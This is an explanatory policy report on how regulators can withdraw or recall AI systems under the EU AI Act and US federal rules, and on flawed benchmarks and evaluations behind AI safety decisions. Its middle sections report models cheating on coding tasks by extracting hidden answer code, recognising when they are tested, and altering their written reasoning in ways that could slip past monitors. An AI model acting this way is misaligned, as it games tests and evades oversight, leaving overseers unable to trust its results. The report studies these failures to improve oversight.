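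Anthropic used the episode to propose a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. The scale has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion. But the scale has no step that turns a score into a deadline, and that step is what makes EASA's formula useful. Anthropic said it would start on precautions immediately for the most severe class but gave no times for the others.

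### What European authorities can order

In the EU, a regulator could act under the AI Act and would not need export law. The Act distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops a system from reaching new users, from a recall, which takes a system out of use where it is already deployed, including by disabling it.

| Article | Who acts | What they can or must do | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately if it breaks the rules | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
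| 79 | National market surveillance authority | Order correction, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | European Commission | Ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | Since 2 August 2026 |

The later dates in the first row come from the July 2026 amendment, known as the Omnibus. Article 79 is therefore in force before most of the requirements it would enforce. For now, it is useful mainly against practices the Act bans outright and breaches of its other rules.

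Under Article 79, an authority with good reason to suspect a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates the system. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority sets a deadline for the provider to take corrective action. If the provider does not take adequate action, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country, and it must inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take similar steps. Another article covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, a possibility EASA also recognises for aircraft.

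Suppose a German authority finds that a medical triage product gives dangerous advice because of the language model it calls. The authority can order the product off the market within three weeks, but the model stays in every other product that uses it, because only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider withdraw a model, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding instead of insisting on withdrawal. That resembles how the Fable 5 affair ended, except that the Commission would have to adopt a formal decision.

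Article 93 includes no transition period for companies whose products use the model. If the maker of a high-risk system changes it substantially, in a way the original assessment did not foresee, the system needs a new assessment before it can go back on the market. Replacing the underlying model could easily count as such a change. A maker that suddenly loses its model might therefore have a replacement ready but be unable to use it until the system is reassessed. The sensible precaution is to name and test a fallback model in the original assessment, much as the FDA's change control plans let a device maker get permission for changes in advance.

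Under Article 111 of the AI Act, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus moved both the rules and this cut-off from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption saves companies from redoing old paperwork, but it also gives the maker of an older system a reason to keep a doubtful model, because replacing it with a better one might bring the whole product under the Act. The Act would be safer if it exempted changes made to remove a known risk.

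General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If a model's weights have been published, even a binding order to withdraw the model would remove few copies beyond those on the developer's own site and the large hosting sites.

### What American agencies must switch off

The US government has also made rules for its own use of AI, through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment, continued monitoring,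 and a way for people to appeal.

If a high-impact use of AI does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. The duty covers only the AI function, so an agency can switch off the model and keep the rest of the computer system. Small, short pilot projects, intelligence agencies, and AI that is part of a national security system are exempt.

Many agencies depend on somebody else's model. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped to develop 72 per cent of the fully operational uses for which agencies reported an origin. Vought lets an agency without access to the model test it by sending it questions and observing the answers. The monitoring must also be able to detect changes to a system already in use. With a shared model, that means detecting updates the developer may not have announced.

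An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use only after finding in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats the duty to provide information about waivers. The test is stricter than the one for the spent-fuel exemptions, where an operator's scheduling problems could count, and those exemptions had no annual check.

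Agencies have hardly used the waiver. In April 2026 FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes a single waiver and gives no total for the government. The Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

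A few agencies stopped or pulled back some uses of AI. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It retired four others or moved them back to the stage before deployment. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had not published an update when FedScoop reported.

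Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in the inventories for 2025 and found that more than 85 per cent of those in operation lacked some of the required information. Most of that data predates the deadline, and a blank field does not prove that nobody did the test. But applying the rule literally the day after the deadline might have forced agencies to switch off a large share of their most consequential AI at once. Some of it is in hospitals, where stopping suddenly is also dangerous. An agency that delays for that reason has a case for a waiver, and should have to make that case in public.

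An agency can more easily decide that a use was never high-impact. Vought lists categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis and the safety functions of critical infrastructure, but an official can rebut the presumption in writing. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 110 systems for which agencies did so, about one for every four that kept the label. The Energy Department removed the label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant around the deadline. In August, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

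Some of these decisions are surely right, since an office assistant that drafts e-mails is rarely the principal basis for anything. But the agency that wants to keep the system also decides whether the duty to stop applies to it. Unlike a waiver, such a decision does not need renewing every year, even if staff gradually come to rely on the model for more.

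## When the evaluation behind an AI approval proves unsound

An agency that keeps an AI system because the system passed a test depends on the test being right. In 2026, audits found serious errors in three well-known tests of AI models. At least 16 per cent of the items were faulty in one test, about 30 per cent in another and 42 per cent in the third.

Developers use scores on tests like these, which measure ability in programming and mathematics, as evidence when they decide how dangerous a model is. The tests themselves are not approvals, and nobody has to pass one to sell a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches its "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI reports that at the first launch under the current version, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and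 determined that the models o3 and o4-mini were below High in every category. Such a determination, based partly on test scores, is the closest thing most general-purpose models have to an approval.

### How a test can mislead

The simplest fault in an evaluation is bad marking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a set of 500 programming problems from public projects. In each problem, a model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three engineers had checked each candidate problem when OpenAI assembled the set in 2024. For the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed, and they found flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests called a new function by a name missing from the description,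 so a correct fix failed unless the model happened to choose the same name.

Those 82 problems are 16 per cent of the set. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 per cent, and the best score had already reached 80.9 per cent.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training, because the problems and their solutions are public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recite details of certain problems or fixes. Nobody knows whether bad marking lowered the scores more than memorization raised them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

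OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. A review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The best pass rate by then was 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model with that pass rate must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

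In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, even though mathematics problems should be easier to mark because each has one right answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch released a new version a month later, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, which suggests that some right answers had been marked wrong under the old one.

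Whether an error in an evaluation is dangerous depends on how the score is used. A hospital is at risk if a test overrates its tumour detector, but a developer checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack is at risk if the test underrates the model's ability.

A marking scheme can also reward the wrong thing, such as length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, before and after an adjustment for length, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. The older GPT-5.1 wrote answers more than twice as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. It scored higher than Sol before the adjustment (64.2 against 55.6) but lower after it (50.9 against 57.0).

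### Cheating, and behaviour that changes during a test

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks. On some of them the model looked for shortcuts. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different results, depending on how it counted such attempts:

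| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense for a buyer who wants the work done properly, but less sense for someone worried about what the model could do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement is probably right, but it depends less on METR's own measurement than METR had planned.

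A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do this in emissions tests, but a trained model can do it without anyone intending it. OpenAI looks for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model, and says that results with such reasoning can be treated much like results from a test the model saw in training. The UK government's AI Security Institute found signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had detected the test in 3.2 per cent of one set of trials and 9 per cent of another.

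These percentages include only awareness that a model puts into words. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness of being tested in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model may be less aware or may show it less. In another of Apollo's tests, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 per cent of samples, so even a model that recognises a test may not know how to pass it.

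Finally, the test may be easier than the real job. GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, but AISI noted that its test networks are smaller and simpler than real ones, so the result could overstate the danger.

### Did a safety decision depend on a faulty test?

Several evaluations behind AI approvals have proved partly unsound. OpenAI used six of its own evaluations to judge whether GPT-5, released in August 2025, could speed up AI research, and found that it "did not meet our High thresholds". The six included SWE-bench Verified and OPQA, a set of 20 real problems that had each delayed an OpenAI project by at least a day. OpenAI dropped OPQA in 2026 because a review had found some of its problems impossible to solve under test conditions.

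The finding would probably have been the same with sound tests. GPT-5 scored 2 per cent on OPQA, so even if half the problems were impossible, it solved only about 4 per cent of the rest. METR tested the model separately and estimated a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, which also pointed to low risk. But OpenAI published no pass mark for any of the six tests and did not say how much each counted, so outsiders cannot redo the decision without the two unsound tests.

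As with GPT-5, the finding on o3 and o4-mini rested partly on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had also used to assess some earlier models. METR estimated o3's time horizon at only an hour and a half, so the o3 and o4-mini finding probably still holds too.

OpenAI says coding results inform its deployment and safety decisions, but it doesn't name any decision that used SWE-bench Pro. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 system cards don't include SWE-bench Pro or FrontierMath among their tests of self-improvement. OpenAI did use Monorepo-Bench for GPT-5.5, but later replaced it because scores were nearing the maximum. That is a milder fault, since the old scores are still accurate even though the test is less useful for assessing newer models.

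So the known damage is small, partly because GPT-5 was far below the threshold, where large errors in a test do no harm. For a model just below the threshold, the same errors could affect whether it gets extra safeguards. OpenAI did not report in either audit that it had gone back to earlier findings that used the benchmark.

### Tracing what a faulty test has touched

When the NRC stopped trusting the Thermo-Lag tests, it asked all nuclear plant operators where they had installed the material. Doing the same for an AI test would require records linking the test to the products in use that relied on it.

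| Record | Reason for needing it | What OpenAI's cards contain |
|---|---|---|
| Version and items of the test | A correction may affect only some items | Often the number of items, such as 477 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified |
| The model's answer to each item | Allows rescoring without a new test | Overall scores |
| Exact version of the model | Versions can behave differently | A name, sometimes with a month |
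| Weight of the test in the decision | Shows whether the decision still stands | A list of tests and the outcome, with pass marks for some |
| Products and customers using the model | Shows who needs a warning | OpenAI's own products at most |

An A320 mechanic can read a part number off the computer, but an AI model's name does not always identify its version. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names, while its Codex and ChatGPT Work products kept the July versions. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes the versions by month, but a company that recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" cannot tell which one it tested.

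Comparing cards does not solve this either. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A later card therefore does not reliably show what an older model scored when the company decided to release it.

One judgement can also depend on another. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement partly because it had already found that modest progress beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but if the GPT-5 evaluation turned out to be wrong, someone would have to reopen both judgements, and a search for models given the faulty test might find only GPT-5.

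OpenAI may well be able to trace all this internally. For GPT-5.6, it wrote a longer report on safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group but published only a summary, to avoid helping attackers. A list of test versions, model versions and decisions would not help attackers, so developers could publish one, starting with decisions in which the model came close to a threshold.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

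Even a sound test may be too small. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, independently. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 100. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the model needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the number of trials required rises to about 47,000.

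Small tests often miss failures that are rare but matter at scale. OpenAI estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT would break its rules on harassment. A test of 1,000 typical replies would have a 92 per cent chance of finding none.

The bound also assumes correct grading. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n and the model needs 60,000 trials.

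The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A developer can produce 30,000 patient descriptions from 100 originals by changing names and ages, but a model that misreads one original will probably misread most of its variants. The test then provides little more evidence than 100 trials, which support a failure rate of 3 per cent. If the model can distinguish the trials from real use, they may provide no evidence of how it performs on real patients.

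### A deadline for a hospital triage model

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to read a short description of each arriving patient and mark those who can safely wait. Doctors notice that it sometimes marks people who are having a heart attack with unusual symptoms as safe to wait. The developer's original test contained hardly any such cases. Estimates of how often the fault will cause serious harm range from 1 in 100,000 patients to 1 in 10,000.

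The hospital sees 200 patients a day. Suppose the regulator accepts an expected 0.1 cases of serious harm before the correction, the limit EASA sets for a whole fleet. As in EASA's formula, the time allowed is the permitted risk divided by the rate at which it builds up:

T = 0.1 ÷ (200 × r)

| Serious harm per patient (r) | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 days |
| 1 in 30,000 | 15 days |
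| 1 in 10,000 | 5 days |

If the rate is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is the deadline. If the regulator allows 50 days and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of patients harmed is one rather than 0.1. The regulator should therefore start with five days and extend the deadline only if better evidence arrives.

The hospital can get that evidence by running the model on old records. Waiting for accidents won't provide it, because even at the worst rate the hospital should expect a serious case only every 50 days. With 60,000 past patients whose outcomes are known, it should find about six dangerous errors at the high rate, and probably one or none at the low rate. If it finds none, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 in 60,000, or 1 in 20,000, and the deadline becomes ten days.

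Nurses could also check everyone the model marks as able to wait. If they catch 90 per cent of its errors, the worst-case rate falls to 1 in 100,000 and the hospital has 50 days. If they catch half, it has ten days. Someone needs to measure the share they catch, since the FAA erred with the 737 MAX by guessing how often people would catch the machine's error.

### Which methods from older sectors transfer

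EASA's formula requires a known failure rate, which AI developers can estimate rather well for common behaviour. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply and counts the bad replies. When it simulated GPT-5.5 this way, the estimates typically differed from the model's real record by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception, compared with a factor of about 70 for the FAA's 737 MAX forecast.

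But this check tested the simulation on a model already in use. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release because it had since changed the method. For forbidden content, the larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories, and failures that kill people are usually rare. When the danger comes from attackers, there is no fixed rate to estimate because they keep trying until something works.

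Inspecting for the fault is harder, because nobody can search a model's weights as reliably as engineers search steel for cracks. The best substitute is to read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. AISI found that monitors that read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only its actions. This advantage may not last. When instructed to change the form of its reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 1.3 per cent of long passages, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. ASN limited how long the reactor lid could stay in service because nobody could inspect it, and the same argument applies to models.

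AI developers have many interim measures available. They can put a filter in front of a model, switch off one function or limit who may use it, often within hours. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in phases because, it said, benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model. Showing that such a measure works is harder, because the proof comes from another evaluation, which may have the same fault as the one in doubt. For example, a model that behaves well because it recognises tests may also behave well when the developer tests the filter.

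The A320 case shows the value of an approved fallback, and AI developers usually have an older version ready. Going back to it may break products built around the newer version through negative flips, which are cases the newer version got right and the older one gets wrong. Faulty tests are a bigger problem, because the older version probably passed the same test. Rolling back can then undo a bad update, but it can't make up for the unsound evaluation. The older version's longer record in service does provide some evidence that it is safe. For the triage model, a safer fallback is the procedure nurses used before the hospital bought it, provided enough of them still know it.

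A replacement should also face a better test than the one that failed, as the barriers that replaced Thermo-Lag did. A new test can easily repeat the old one's flaws. OpenAI moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, which also takes its tasks from the history of software projects, and found overly strict tests and vague descriptions there too. People had written those tests to check one particular change, so they can reject valid solutions that take a different approach. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write specifically for evaluation. That removes this weakness, but outsiders cannot audit the tasks if they stay inside the company.

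AI is better placed than the older sectors in three respects. Developers can update every copy on their own servers in a day. They can also keep logs of what a model did, which is impossible with a fire barrier, though privacy limits how the logs can be used. OpenAI's simulations, for example, draw only on data from users who allow it. Finally, tests are easier to repeat. The NRC needed years of furnace tests, each of which destroyed a specimen, whereas Epoch released a corrected benchmark within a month of a public warning and kept the old version available for comparison. Repeating a test requires the original model, however, so a developer that deletes a retired model can no longer find out whether its approval was sound.

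AI models can also help find faulty tests. OpenAI used them to screen all 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which would have taken engineers much longer, but the engineers found more broken tasks than the models did.

### Triggers for a new evaluation

Several developers have tied new evaluations to a model's progress. The first version of OpenAI's framework, in December 2023, called for them with every doubling of effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for them with every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. These rules prompt new evaluations when a model becomes more capable, but not when an earlier test of an unchanged model turns out to be wrong.

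The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to update their report on a model if they have reason to think the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. One of the listed reasons is a development that undermines the validity of the evaluations. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

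The rule that reopens a decision when a test proves invalid is the most useful of these, because it requires no work until that happens. It still needs a numerical threshold, because every large benchmark has a few bad items, and a developer that had to reopen its decisions for each one would soon stop looking for them. A reasonable rule would require a review when the corrected score could cross a pass mark, which again means that the developer has to publish one.

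### Approvals that expire

An expiry date ends an approval even if nobody has noticed a fault. Aircraft type certificates have no expiry date. Under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, however, a certificate from an independent assessor will last at most four years, or five for AI in products such as medical devices. The holder can then apply for an extension, which requires a new assessment. Most high-risk systems outside regulated products have no certificate to expire, because the provider assesses its own system.

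Four years is a long time for an AI approval to last. SWE-bench Verified was retired 18 months after its launch. A shorter period would suit models better, but only if assessors can keep up. When Europe introduced stricter rules for medical devices, many old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and there were too few assessors to replace them in time. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many devices to 2027 or 2028, because hospitals might otherwise have run short of safe products. If AI approvals expire faster than assessors can renew them, the regulator will keep extending the expiry dates and everyone will learn to ignore them.

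Cost is a serious objection for small companies. The SWE-bench Verified audit took at least 828 reviews by engineers (138 problems with six reviewers each) just to check one test. OpenAI can easily afford this, but the maker of a triage product for a few hospitals may not be able to. Shared tests would spread the cost, but a mistake in one could then affect many approvals. Repeated testing also gives models more chances to learn the items, so tests have to be replaced more often.

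Delay can also be dangerous, because patients stay with the defective model if the corrected one has to wait for a full assessment. The FDA's change control plans avoid this by settling the tests in advance. An expiry rule should make the same exception for repairs, and should not force a hospital to switch off a working system on a fixed day because an assessor is late.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore oil platforms have needed one since the 1990s. Buhl and colleagues proposed them for advanced AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). For the triage model, the top claim might be that it causes serious harm to fewer than 1 in 100,000 patients. Supporting claims would cover how often the model errs and how often nurses catch the errors, and each would have its own tests.

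This would solve much of the tracing problem, because when a test fails, anyone could see which claims depended on it. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, also from 2024, Cârlan and colleagues went further and proposed partly automated checks that flag a claim for revision when measurements in service no longer support it.

The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. A safety case for AI therefore needs a critic who has access to the evidence and is free to publish.

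Outside testers are not yet fully free to publish their findings. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
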